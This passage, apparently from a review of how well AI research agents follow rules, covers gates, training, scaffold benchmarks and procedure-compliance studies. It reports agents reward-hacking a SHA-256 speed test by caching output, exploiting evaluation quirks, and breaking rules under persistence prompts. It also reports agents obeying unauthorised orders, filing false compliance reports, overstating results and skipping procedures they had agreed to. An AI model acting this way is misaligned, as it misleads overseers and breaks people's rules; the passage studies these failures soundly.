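For the training experiment, AgentLTL's developers used Qwen3-4B, a model far smaller than any of the seven in the enforcement test. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The reward for each attempt was

R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25D

C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. D measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference run, and equals e^(−d), where d is the weighted total of the differences. An extra call adds 1 to d, and calling the right tool with the wrong inputs adds 0.5. An agent that makes one of each mistake gets D = e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

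With a reward of this form, an agent can gain by breaking a rule if doing so makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. In the earlier example with weights 3, 2 and 1, breaking the weight-1 rule lowers the reward by 0.083, while a correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format. Leaving D aside, training would favour breaking the rule whenever this raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 37 percentage points. A strict gate enforces the rule regardless of the effect on the answer. A trainer who wants a rule to hold without exception would have to give it a much larger weight or set the whole reward to zero when the agent breaks it.

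On the 360 benchmark tasks used in the enforcement test, mean compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 after training, and accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The trained model answered more tasks correctly than four of the seven larger models did without enforcement, although those models had no special training for such tasks. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, the model often got stuck in loops and broke ordering rules repeatedly, so some of the gain in compliance came from stopping sooner.

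Shorter runs can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose where run length stayed similar. On 39 tasks covering two patterns left out of training, it rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Another 39 tasks gave the tools unfamiliar names from fields such as finance and genomics. Accuracy on these rose from 23.1% to 61.5%, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a list of tool names. The test least like the training tasks used a single template whose structure and main tools never appeared in training. Accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, or from 4 to 14 correct runs out of 30.

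Training failed on deeply nested loops, in which the agent repeats one series of steps inside another and chooses between tools along the way. Accuracy on the hardest template stayed at 0%. On a simplified version included in the training, the number of correct answers fell from six out of seven to one, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. The developers suggest that the untrained model had followed the rules almost by accident, with very short runs. That could explain its high compliance, but not its six correct answers. Research projects often have this nested structure, for instance when an agent tunes several methods on several datasets and decides after each run what to try next.

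### Gate or training?

The study doesn't show which safeguard works better. The developers tested enforcement on models of 26 billion parameters or more and trained one with 4 billion. Their appendices contain no enforcement results for the small model, before or after training, and no results for a trained version of any larger model. A fair comparison would run one model under four conditions: with neither safeguard, with enforcement, with training, and with both. With both, the agent might break so few rules that the gate rarely mattered, or it might respond badly to warnings because it saw none in training.

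The effect of the rules during training is also uncertain. Half of the reward was for correct answers and similarity to a reference run, and the developers do not report training a model without the compliance score. Rewarding correct answers alone might have produced much of the gain in accuracy, and perhaps some of the gain in compliance, since following the procedure is one way to reach the answer.

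The experiments all used integer arithmetic, with tools that never fail and always give the same output for the same input, and a program determines the correct sequence of calls in advance. In research, results are noisy, downloads break, and often nobody knows beforehand which steps a project will need. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a model can keep to a stated order than of whether it can follow a research protocol.

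### A rule about evidence in real code

One part of the AgentLTL study comes closer to research. Three models had to find where a function or class was defined in real open-source projects. One rule required every file, function and class named in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. This rule tests for unsupported claims, but the developers applied it only after the runs and did not use it to block calls or for training.

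No model gave an answer that was both correct and supported in more than 4.1% of runs. Qwen3.5-397B found the right location about half the time but never satisfied the rule, probably because it often relied on memorized information about well-known projects. A single unsupported name broke the rule, so one long answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names had support.

The developers then gave the models a stricter prompt that prohibited using prior knowledge and told the agent to admit when it couldn't find the answer. Qwen3.5-397B opened an average of seven more files per run, and its share of correct answers rose from 49.7% to 59.7%. Yet only 3.7% of its runs satisfied the rule, and about 92% of those were refusals to answer, which satisfy the rule because they name nothing that could be unsupported. The compliance rate hardly reflected the considerable improvement in the model's work.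 Nearly half of all runs by a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, satisfied the rule but ended without a correct answer.

### When permitted steps add up to a violation

An agent can also follow every rule for the individual steps and still break a policy that applies to the whole project. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. Its examples come from insurance and purchasing, but the mechanisms transfer easily to research. Suppose an agent analyses a medical trial with 1,000 patients, and the laboratory requires a statistician to review the analysis if it leaves out more than 50 of them.

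Kurady and colleagues use the term "threshold laundering" for cases where a gate checks the right number too early. The agent excludes 40 patients while cleaning the data, and the gate correctly lets the work continue. A later step correctly excludes 20 more patients who have no blood tests. The analysis now leaves out 60 patients, but the gate has already run. Running the same gate again on the final dataset fixes this.

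A cumulative sum violation occurs when no gate checks the total. For example, the scaffold might limit each step to excluding 30 patients. Three steps that exclude 20 each would all stay within that limit but again exclude 60 in total. Moving a gate wouldn't help, because the scaffold first needs one that keeps a running total.

Authority creep affects who gets to decide. Suppose the statistician must also step in if the data contain three or more unexplained anomalies, and the agent finds four. One step treats two similar records as the same patient, another judges an odd reading to be within tolerance, and a third attributes a gap in the data to a holiday. Each judgment is defensible, and any one alone would leave three anomalies, enough to involve the statistician. But together they leave only one, so the statistician isn't involved, even though no step had the authority to decide that.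 To prevent this, the gate has to count the anomalies in the original data instead of accepting the number it receives.

The fourth mechanism, context collapse, can defeat even a careful human review. The agent's first notes record that most of the treatment's effect comes from one hospital, which replaced its blood-pressure monitors during the trial. The next summary mentions the hospital but not the monitors, and the final report mentions only "some variation between sites". Each version is consistent with the one before it, but the statistician approves the report because it omits the fact that would have changed the decision. Kurady and colleagues cite a study of financial documents in which the share of such context-setting facts fell from 25% to 9% after one round of compression. The remedy is to keep the original notes and base the decision on them.

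Kurady and colleagues argue that no check limited to one step can catch these violations, however accurate it is, because no single step contains the necessary information. This follows from their definition and seems right. They describe a system for detecting such violations but report no experiment with it, so they can't say how often the violations occur or how many the system would find.

The argument also doesn't apply to every automatic check. Rules in AgentLTL cover the whole sequence of calls, and the policy function that Kaptein and colleagues define takes the agent's entire path as an input. Either could handle the first two mechanisms, for example with a rule that the gate must run again after any exclusion before the agent can write the report. A monitor could detect a violation of that rule during the run.

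The other two are harder because someone has to judge what the agent's work means, such as whether an odd reading matters or whether a summary has lost something important. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that recounting from the original record is impossible if an earlier step deleted the evidence, and that deciding again from the full record can take nearly as much effort as doing the work without automation. They also warn that a recount by a similar language model may repeat the original judgments.

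## Benchmarks that vary the model and the scaffold

The AgentLTL experiments don't show whether enforcement or training has more effect. Benchmarks might help, because researchers have run many combinations of models and scaffolds on research tasks. *AstaBench* (2025), for example, covers 57 agents. But two agents often differ in both model and scaffold, so a difference in their scores could come from either. The comparison of Faraday with its larger rivals had this problem.

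A crossed design avoids it. Researchers run each of several models in each of several scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same budget. The score of model m in scaffold s is then

score(m, s) = average + M(m) + S(s) + I(m, s) + chance

M(m) is the model's advantage averaged over all scaffolds, and S(s) is the scaffold's advantage averaged over all models. I(m, s) is the interaction, which is positive when a model and a scaffold perform better together than their separate advantages predict. Only repeated runs can separate the interaction from chance.

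### Short research tasks

*Act As a Real Researcher* comes fairly close to this design. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks that researchers wrote from their own experience, such as reviewing a manuscript. The paper reports results for 16 of the 21 possible combinations of seven models and three scaffolds. The scaffolds are Claude Code, which is Anthropic's coding agent; Hermes Agent, which has a large set of specialised tools; and Mini-SWE-Agent, which is deliberately minimal. Three models have results in all three scaffolds, shown here as the percentage of tasks solved.

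| Model | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | Mini-SWE-Agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| Average | 58.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 60.4 |

The averages differ by 8 points between models but only 3.4 between scaffolds. The best result, 68.3%, came from the strongest model in the simplest scaffold, and the team suggests that over-engineered scaffolds hold strong models back. The evidence for this is weak. Opus solved 56 tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent and 51 in Claude Code, apparently with one attempt at each. If three equally good scaffolds each gave a 65% chance on every task, luck alone would put the best and worst about nine points apart on average. (The real effect of luck is smaller, because some tasks are easy for every agent and others are nearly impossible.)

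One task even favours the more complex scaffold. The agent reviews a manuscript whose data are probably invented, since all the results end in the same digits. Only Opus in Claude Code noticed the repeated digits; the same model in Hermes Agent found many lesser flaws but missed this one. The content of AARRI-Bench's tasks is close to research, but agents finish nearly all of them in under ten minutes, so the benchmark can't show how a scaffold affects a long project.

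### The same models in different scaffolds for hours

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In each task, the agent improves a working but deliberately weak program, such as a model's training code. An automated grader scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

Seven models first did every task three times in Claude Code. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when comparing their average scores, but only 0.122 when comparing their best of three runs. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less consistently.

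The researchers then ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own scaffold and in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code is also Opus's own scaffold, so this gave eight distinct combinations. Each model's best-of-three score changed by at most 0.035 across scaffolds. Average scores changed a little more. GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 and Kimi gained 0.055 in their developers' scaffolds. The three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold, and Opus led GPT-5.5 in Claude Code by 0.076, four times GPT-5.5's gain from its own scaffold.

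Li and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly affects stability. If three runs score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, a scaffold that raises the third to 0.8 increases the average from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the best score unchanged. Stability matters for safeguards because a team that runs a project once can't pick the best of three results. But the scaffolds in the study are general coding tools that differ in many ways, so we can't infer from the small differences in their results how much a gate on scientific claims would add.

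### When the scaffold matters more

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found much larger effects with AiScientist, a system unrelated to the AI Scientist. A coordinating agent assigns work to specialists that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. The coordinator sees only short summaries and an index of files, while the details stay in a shared workspace.

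The team calls this file-based memory File-as-Bus. Each file has a stated purpose and a list of the agents that may read or write to it. The system keeps earlier versions of plans, and agents may add to the logs of experiments and failures but not rewrite them. A specialist that starts with an empty context can therefore find out what its predecessor tried and why it failed.

In PaperBench, one of the two task suites, agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 24 hours for each. The team tested two models, each with the same three scaffolds, two of which are simple reference agents from the benchmark's developers. GPT-5.4 graded the results out of 100.

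| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 19.3 | 20.6 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 33.7 |

The scaffold mattered more than the model on this benchmark. AiScientist beat the better reference agent by 10 to 11 points, while switching models changed the score by two or three points. Grading the full suite cost about $832, which limited repeat runs. The paper also reports a score of 29.5 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but that setup changes both the model and the scaffold.

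The second suite, MLE-Bench Lite, has 22 machine-learning competitions, and the main score is the share in which the agent earns a medal. Only two of the four scaffolds, AiScientist and AIDE, ran with both Gemini and GLM-5; the others ran with one model each. AiScientist earned medals in 81.8% of competitions with each model, while AIDE earned them in 45.5% with Gemini and 34.9% with GLM-5.

In an ablation with GLM-5, removing the shared files lowered the PaperBench score by 6.4 points, more than half of AiScientist's lead over BasicAgent. On MLE-Bench Lite, the medal rate fell by 31.8 points to about 50%, below the 65.2% that a rival scaffold, ML-Master 2.0, reached with the same model. The agents still produced valid submissions but won far fewer silver and gold medals, so the files seem to have helped mostly with later improvements. Neither benchmark measures whether the agents described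 their work accurately.

These benchmarks disagree because the scaffold's share of performance is not fixed. AiScientist was compared with simple agents, using two models of similar strength, whereas Li and colleagues compared mature scaffolds. A poor scaffold can lower scores a lot, particularly if it loses information. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* gives an example in which one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a set of unfamiliar games. The original scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and gradually dropped its oldest actions. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), and cut the text the model generated to a sixth of the original amount. Games differ greatly from research, but long research projects also depend on remembering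 what has already failed.

### Reusing experience

Li and colleagues stopped agents about halfway through a task and had each continue from the same program in two ways, once with its experience intact and once with its context, notes and code comments erased. Experience improved the next version of the program for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. In a smaller number of cases, it did harm by preserving a premature conclusion or tying the agent to a mediocre solution.

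In a second experiment, each model wrote down lessons from a task it had completed and received them when it started other tasks. The model and scaffold otherwise stayed the same, so this tests the effect of written advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored lowest without lessons, improved most, by 0.093 on average. Its lessons focused on checking constraints, verifying results and undoing failed changes. The number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Opus's average score rose by only 0.001, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell by 0.017. Written procedures may help most when a model lacks the habits they describe, but one model's results are weak evidence for this.

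Gemini's lessons also passed on a way to cheat. One task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a digital fingerprint of a file. Gemini used a trick it had recorded as useful general knowledge under the name "semantic mocking". It computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored answer during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. Unchecked memory can therefore carry reward hacking from one project to the next.

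*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports a related gap on tasks outside research. GPT-5.4 recorded a growing amount of correct information about its environment but still performed far worse than other models, apparently because it didn't use what it had recorded.

### How a fixed procedure can cost capability

An older benchmark, AutoExperiment, compared agents that followed a fixed sequence of steps with agents that chose each action themselves. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) gave agents a machine-learning paper and its code with one or more functions removed. The agents had to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. The fixed sequence was to retrieve relevant text and code, fill in the function and then run the experiment.

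With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks in the fixed version and 35.3% in the free one. The stronger reasoning model o3-mini passed 27.8% and 33.3%, respectively. The comparison is small, but it tests both models in both versions. The results suggest that the effect of the fixed procedure depends on the model, because it hurt GPT-4o much more. However, o3-mini's percentages are consistent with a test of just 36 tasks, in which case it passed only two more tasks in the free version.

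Debugging explains part of the difference. The free agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time, but 29% of runs recovered to a working state and 19% ended with correct code. The fixed pipeline had no step for repairing a crash. A rigid procedure reduces an agent's capability whenever it rules out an action that turns out to be necessary.

Kim and colleagues also tested every combination of three prompting styles, four ways of managing memory, and two models. One style asked for a brief thought before each action, and a more demanding one also required a research plan and a reflection each time. When the agent could see its full history, the demanding style lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 38.9% to 29.7% and GPT-4o mini's from 24.3% to 8.1%. When the agent could see only its latest step, the demanding style was better for both models, perhaps because the repeated plan replaced the missing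 history. These differences come from few tasks, and even the best combination was not significantly better than the second best.

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now very old models, but the distinction between checking an agent's work and prescribing the order of its steps still matters. Xu and colleagues' checking layer for software repair raised scores, so a check doesn't have to take away the agent's freedom to investigate.

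### From ResearchGym to newer models

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set a harder test in *ResearchGym*. They took five prominent papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent a method better than the remaining baselines. GPT-5 beat the baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In that one run, it also outperformed the paper's own method.

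The comparison of scaffolds is far from a crossed design, because Claude Code ran Opus 4.5 and Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex. One variant kept GPT-5 and added a tool for running experiments in parallel. Average performance, as a fraction of the papers' own results, fell from 0.39 to 0.13 because the model couldn't manage the tool. In one run, the agent saw empty logs, assumed that its three jobs had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

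Newer models do considerably better on research work, although no one has shown how much of the improvement comes from their scaffolds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

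AI agents still have difficulty inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents an Epoch AI test in which agents try to match a recent human advance they have never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

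The agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch measured the improvement itself, so the exaggeration didn't affect the result, but the write-ups alone would have misled a supervisor. The test compares agents with human researchers and doesn't separate the model from the scaffold, so it can't show whether a gate on claims or better training would have prevented the exaggeration. Some weaknesses may be common to many systems, since *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found similar patterns of error in four agents.

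### Why a higher score is weak evidence of a safeguard

Developers usually improve a scaffold by watching it work on tasks like those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues' attempt to automate this shows that the gains can be narrow. Opus 4.8 studied LongCat-2.0's behaviour on three tasks from one category and revised the scaffold over four rounds. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks in the category, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the same scaffold. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

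The revised scaffold included a sensible safeguard, an instruction for the agent to save its best verified version and restore it before finishing. It also included an instruction to work out what the scoring program actually rewards, which can raise a score by encouraging shortcuts. Readers can't tell from the benchmark total which instruction produced the gain.

Shortcuts were fairly common even without this advice. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 classify the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all. It classified 16 as exploiting some peculiarity of the evaluation, half of them by GPT-5.5. A manual check confirmed only three solutions as new approaches. Li and colleagues don't describe a manual check of the shortcuts, so that count is less certain.

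Models with similar scores can also work differently. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 0.663 and 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at turning its changes into working code, while Gemini scored higher on keeping its progress and recovering from setbacks. But Gemini submitted only about 2.5 versions per run for evaluation, compared with GPT-5.5's 10, so it had few setbacks to recover from. Gemini's average score is therefore of little help in choosing a safeguard for it, and its recovery score might be misleading.

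To judge a safeguard, researchers need to look at how the agent got its result. In a ResearchGym run on matching images with text, Claude Code reported 79.0% accuracy in one direction and 79.3% in the other. Both were real measurements, but they came from different configurations, each of which scored only 0.1% in the opposite direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues discovered this when they verified the run, and they threw out the result.

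## Benchmarks of whether agents follow procedures they have been given

Some benchmarks score how an agent does a task as well as the result. Researchers give the agent a written procedure and then compare its log with that procedure. Most of these tests come from customer service, office work and software development, where procedures are often precise enough for a program to check whether the agent followed them. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents follow rules than of whether following rules improves research.

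### Scoring the steps

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on more than 900 customer-service cases. For example, a bank's rules might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity and check the account balance before transferring money. The agent reads these rules in ordinary language, while a second system has the same rules as code and uses the same tools and data.

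The agent passes only if the rules permitted its action, the final database matches the one the coded system produces, and every required check came before the action that depended on it. The last condition is needed because an agent could skip the identity check and still leave the database correct if the customer happened to be legitimate. Reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, but other strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of cases.

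The most frequent error in *AgentOrca* (2025), the benchmark's first version, was skipping or misordering steps, ahead of misjudging whether the rules allowed an action. Models rarely misused the tools themselves, which matches the pattern in the AgentLTL experiments. When another model played a customer who kept pressing for a forbidden action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 51% to 26%.

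Scoring an agent's route as well as its outcome can also change which safeguard looks best. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tests agents on technical support for phone customers. Its checks require the agent to diagnose a fault before trying to fix it and to verify the fix afterwards, which would be equally sensible when debugging an experiment. An ordinary agent reached the right outcome by a valid route in 17.5% of 160 runs. The rate was 13.1% with a rival guard called PolicyGuard and 56.2% with a system that guided the agent through the whole workflow. Anand and colleagues likewise found that agents did better when a blocked call came with advice about the next step.

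Compliance rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the standards differ so much. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. By that standard, a research agent with four required steps could skip the baseline and the held-out test and still count as adherent.

### Many rules at once

*SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark of industrial procedures, gives agents a procedure to carry out as their task. A company handbook instead applies in the background to whatever task someone requests, and a laboratory's rules on data, consent and authorship are closer to a handbook.

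*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated companies with files, email and chat. The agents received handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and 65 ordinary requests, such as dealing with the day's email. The researchers changed the rules for every task so that an agent couldn't rely on a policy it remembered from training. Programs checked about 13 criteria per task, and 28% of these tested whether the agent had avoided something the handbook forbids. In some tasks the right action was to stop and notify someone.

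The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Allowing a single failure roughly doubled the leading models' scores. By the same p^k calculation as before, if the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 13 in only about a third of trials.

*OctoBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can follow many instructions at once, and a model judges each log against a checklist. MiniMax's *production grade benchmark for coding agents* reports that every model passed at least 80% of the individual checks but satisfied all the rules in only 10% to 30% of cases. A research agent given a dozen standing rules would probably break at least one in most runs, although some breaches would matter far more than others.

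In Panavas and colleagues' tests, a higher reasoning setting did not reliably improve scores. It raised Opus 4.8's score by 3 percentage points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's, and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

Research agents spend much of their time writing code, so tests of coding agents are closer to what they do. Developers often leave standing instructions for such agents in a project file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares these files with the changes that agents later made to the code. Of the 2,053 checkable instructions, agents always followed 54%, never followed 37%, and sometimes followed 8%. The average compliance rate was 59.8% overall and 34.0% for the 50 instructions about the development process.

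This all-or-nothing pattern could mean that only some instructions suit agents. It may also be partly an artefact, because an instruction that applied to a single change can only score 0% or 100%. The paper treats the rates for individual instructions as rough signals.

*VISTA* (2026) reports a similar difference in how well agents follow rules about the product and rules about the process. Agents built web applications from designs and were told to look at a screenshot before writing each page and to audit the page afterwards. They generally obeyed rules about which software to use. But according to the logs, they looked at no screenshots in 44.5% of runs and didn't audit individual pages in 73.0%. Lack of ability doesn't explain the skipped screenshots, since Codex can read images but opened no screenshots in 71.1% of its runs. The figure for Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent,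 was 21.8%.

Agents follow some process rules without exception. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, two of which left readable tool calls. Those two ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps, including steps without a rules file, so the file can't be the reason. Training has probably made running the tests a habit, though the tasks also asked for new tests. A written rule adds little when agents already follow a procedure by habit, and it may not be enough to make them follow an unfamiliar one, such as auditing a page against a screenshot.

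### When the goal conflicts with a rule

In most of these tasks, an agent can finish the job and follow the rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which it can't do both. For example, a payment may lack its second signature, or a dataset may include records of study participants who have withdrawn consent. The agent should do the permitted part, stop, and report what remains. Nobody is available to approve an exception. To decide whether the agent broke the rule, a program checks whether the protected item changed, so the agent's explanations can't affect the score.

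Each scenario has one version with the rule in an internal document, one in which the user states the same rule, and one with no rule. Twelve open-weight models did the tasks in the two versions with a rule, both with and without a persistence instruction. Including the control experiments, there were 13,968 runs.

With persistence, the agent started with an instruction to complete the task. If it stopped early, the scaffold sent it a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder was labeled as automatic and not from the user.

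The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation for six of the models and the average for all twelve. The last column shows how often each model took the same action when no rule forbade it.

| Model | Rule in a document, without → with persistence | Rule from the user, without → with persistence | Acted when no rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 → 89.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 | 79.4 |
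| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 → 80.9 | 1.5 → 12.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0 → 72.2 | 5.2 → 12.4 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 → 14.4 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 93.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 94.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 32.2 → 43.6 | 4.7 → 8.5 | 88.0 |

In one scenario, Gemma 4 12B was tasked with paying out a research grant that still lacked a signature. It correctly stopped and reported the problem. After the second reminder, it noted that the exception procedure was meant for a different situation but used it to make the payment anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model refused to pay despite six reminders.

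Every task with a rule contained a conflict, so the 43.6% violation rate does not estimate how often agents would break rules in ordinary work. If one task in 20 had such a conflict, the same behaviour would produce violations in about 2% of tasks.

### How much is due to the model and how much to the scaffold

With persistence and the rule in a document, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The scaffold was nearly the same for all models, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94% of tasks when there was no rule, so its low violation rate wasn't simply due to reluctance to act. Size doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B are about the same size, but without persistence Qwen broke document rules in 2.1% of runs and Gemma in 66.0%.

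The scaffold varied slightly, because its built-in instructions to keep working differ between models and the gpt-oss models received an extra passage. Without any of these instructions, the rates still ranged from 0.5% to 66.0%. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that models differ in their dispositions, though it can't show which part of their training is responsible.

The persistence instruction is part of the scaffold, so the experiment also shows that a scaffold can cause violations. Lee and colleagues found 439 pairs of runs in which a model broke the rule only when given the persistence instruction. Their published rates imply that in about 83 pairs the model broke the rule only without it, so chance explains some of the 439 but not most. In half of the 439 pairs, the violation came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause it. When the scaffold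 sent only the label, without telling the agent to continue, violations didn't change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons.

The persistence instruction did less harm in models that broke fewer rules, but its effect did not clearly disappear. For the six models that broke document rules most often, the average violation rate rose from 61% to 80% with the instruction. For the other six, it rose from 3.4% to 7.1%, a much smaller increase in percentage points, but the odds of a violation more than doubled in both groups. A developer who measures violations without a persistence instruction and then adds one for long runs may therefore underestimate the risk, even with a model that rarely breaks rules.

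The position of the rule had an even larger effect than persistence. With persistence on, the average rate was 43.6% when the rule was in a document and 8.5% when the user stated it. Moving important rules into the task instruction is therefore an easy change to the scaffold with a large apparent benefit. Part of that benefit may arise because the user's version also named the items that the rule covered, so the agent did not have to judge which ones it applied to. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand, and copying a laboratory's whole handbook into the instruction might only recreate the problem of many rules at once.

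Lee and colleagues tested only one scaffold and no proprietary models. They also didn't test models trained to be persistent, although they cite a recent incident in which such agents turned to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. They didn't try the most obvious fix either, which is to instruct the agent to keep working but add that stopping when a rule blocks the task counts as finishing. The same conflict arises in research whenever a scaffold includes an instruction to continue until a new method beats the baseline. If the method is no better, the agent can satisfy that instruction only by breaking a rule or misreporting the result.

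### Forgetting, misjudging, over-obeying and concealing

A compliance rate combines several kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent that has forgotten a rule might need only a reminder, whereas one that remembers the rule and overrides it needs a gate or different training.

Forgetting seems to explain few of the violations in *Unfinished-Bench*. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. A Claude model judged a sample of 98 such violations and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of them. Forgetting probably matters more in longer work. MiniMax reports that most models follow instructions less well as the number of turns increases. Trials in *HANDBOOK.md* averaged only about 30 tool calls, and the scaffold never had to condense the context,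 so they are weak evidence about projects that last for days.

An agent misjudges when it knows the rule but applies it wrongly. In one of Panavas and colleagues' finance tasks, a manager had to approve any unexplained item above $5,000. Opus 4.8 found the approval for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it, but confused the junior analyst who had incurred the expense with the company's controller and cleared the item. Repeating the rule wouldn't have helped, because the agent was already trying to follow it. A program that compared the approver's identity with the list of managers would have caught the error. Few research rules are that easy to check with a program, so misjudgment may be the hardest of these failures to prevent with a gate.

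Over-obeying means putting the user's immediate goal above a rule that limits it. In another of their tasks, a vice-president without the necessary authority ordered an employee's dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial the researchers examined. In one, it searched for the required authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway. The user's goal was also the most common justification in *Unfinished-Bench*, where the judge found it in 83% of sampled violations. These are the agents' stated reasons, which may not be the real causes. In 30% of violations, the agent claimed that an exception applied, and it is hard to tell whether that was an honest misreading or an excuse.

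Agents can conceal any of these failures. Of 178 violations in Lee and colleagues' sample, 60 ended with a report that falsely claimed compliance. In another 49, the agent described what it had done without calling it a violation. It disclosed the violation in 67 and left it out in only two. A supervisor who looked only for missing information would therefore overlook most of the concealed violations, because reports often mention the relevant action but describe it in harmless terms. The six models with the most violations disclosed fewer than half of theirs, while each of the others disclosed most of its own.

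An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. Opus 4.8 told the real controller that every item above $5,000 had a documented approval, apparently because it had wrongly concluded that this was true. In one of the medical-billing tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to check that a patient's laboratory results were recent enough, but it never opened them and then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. That is harder to excuse, since the agent's own log contained no such check. In 8.3% of runs in *VISTA*, agents claimed that a failed check had passed. Comparing the report with the log would expose the false reports by Gemini and the *VISTA* agents, but exposing Opus's would also require someone to verify its judgment about the approvals.

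### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

Skipped checks don't always involve a conflict between a goal and a rule. Sometimes the agent could complete the task by the required method but takes a quicker one. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied this by asking agents to check 50 files that contained planted errors. The required method was to open each file separately, but the agents also had a tool that processed many files in one batch. Shin defines the compliance gap as

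CG = VCR − ACR

VCR is the share of sessions in which the agent says it will follow the procedure or has followed it, and ACR is the share in which the log shows that it did.

In the default condition, the six models never opened a file individually in 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

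The 0% compliance rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The paper gives the default prompt as "check these files". If the agents received no more specific instruction, batching the files broke no rule, although Claude's agreement suggests that the procedure appeared somewhere. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to between 90% and 100% for four models, but left GPT-4o at 0% and Llama 3.3 at 10%. Mentioning a deadline, which has nothing to do with the method, raised average compliance to about 75%. One correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. These results fit poorly with Shin's description of the gap as structural.

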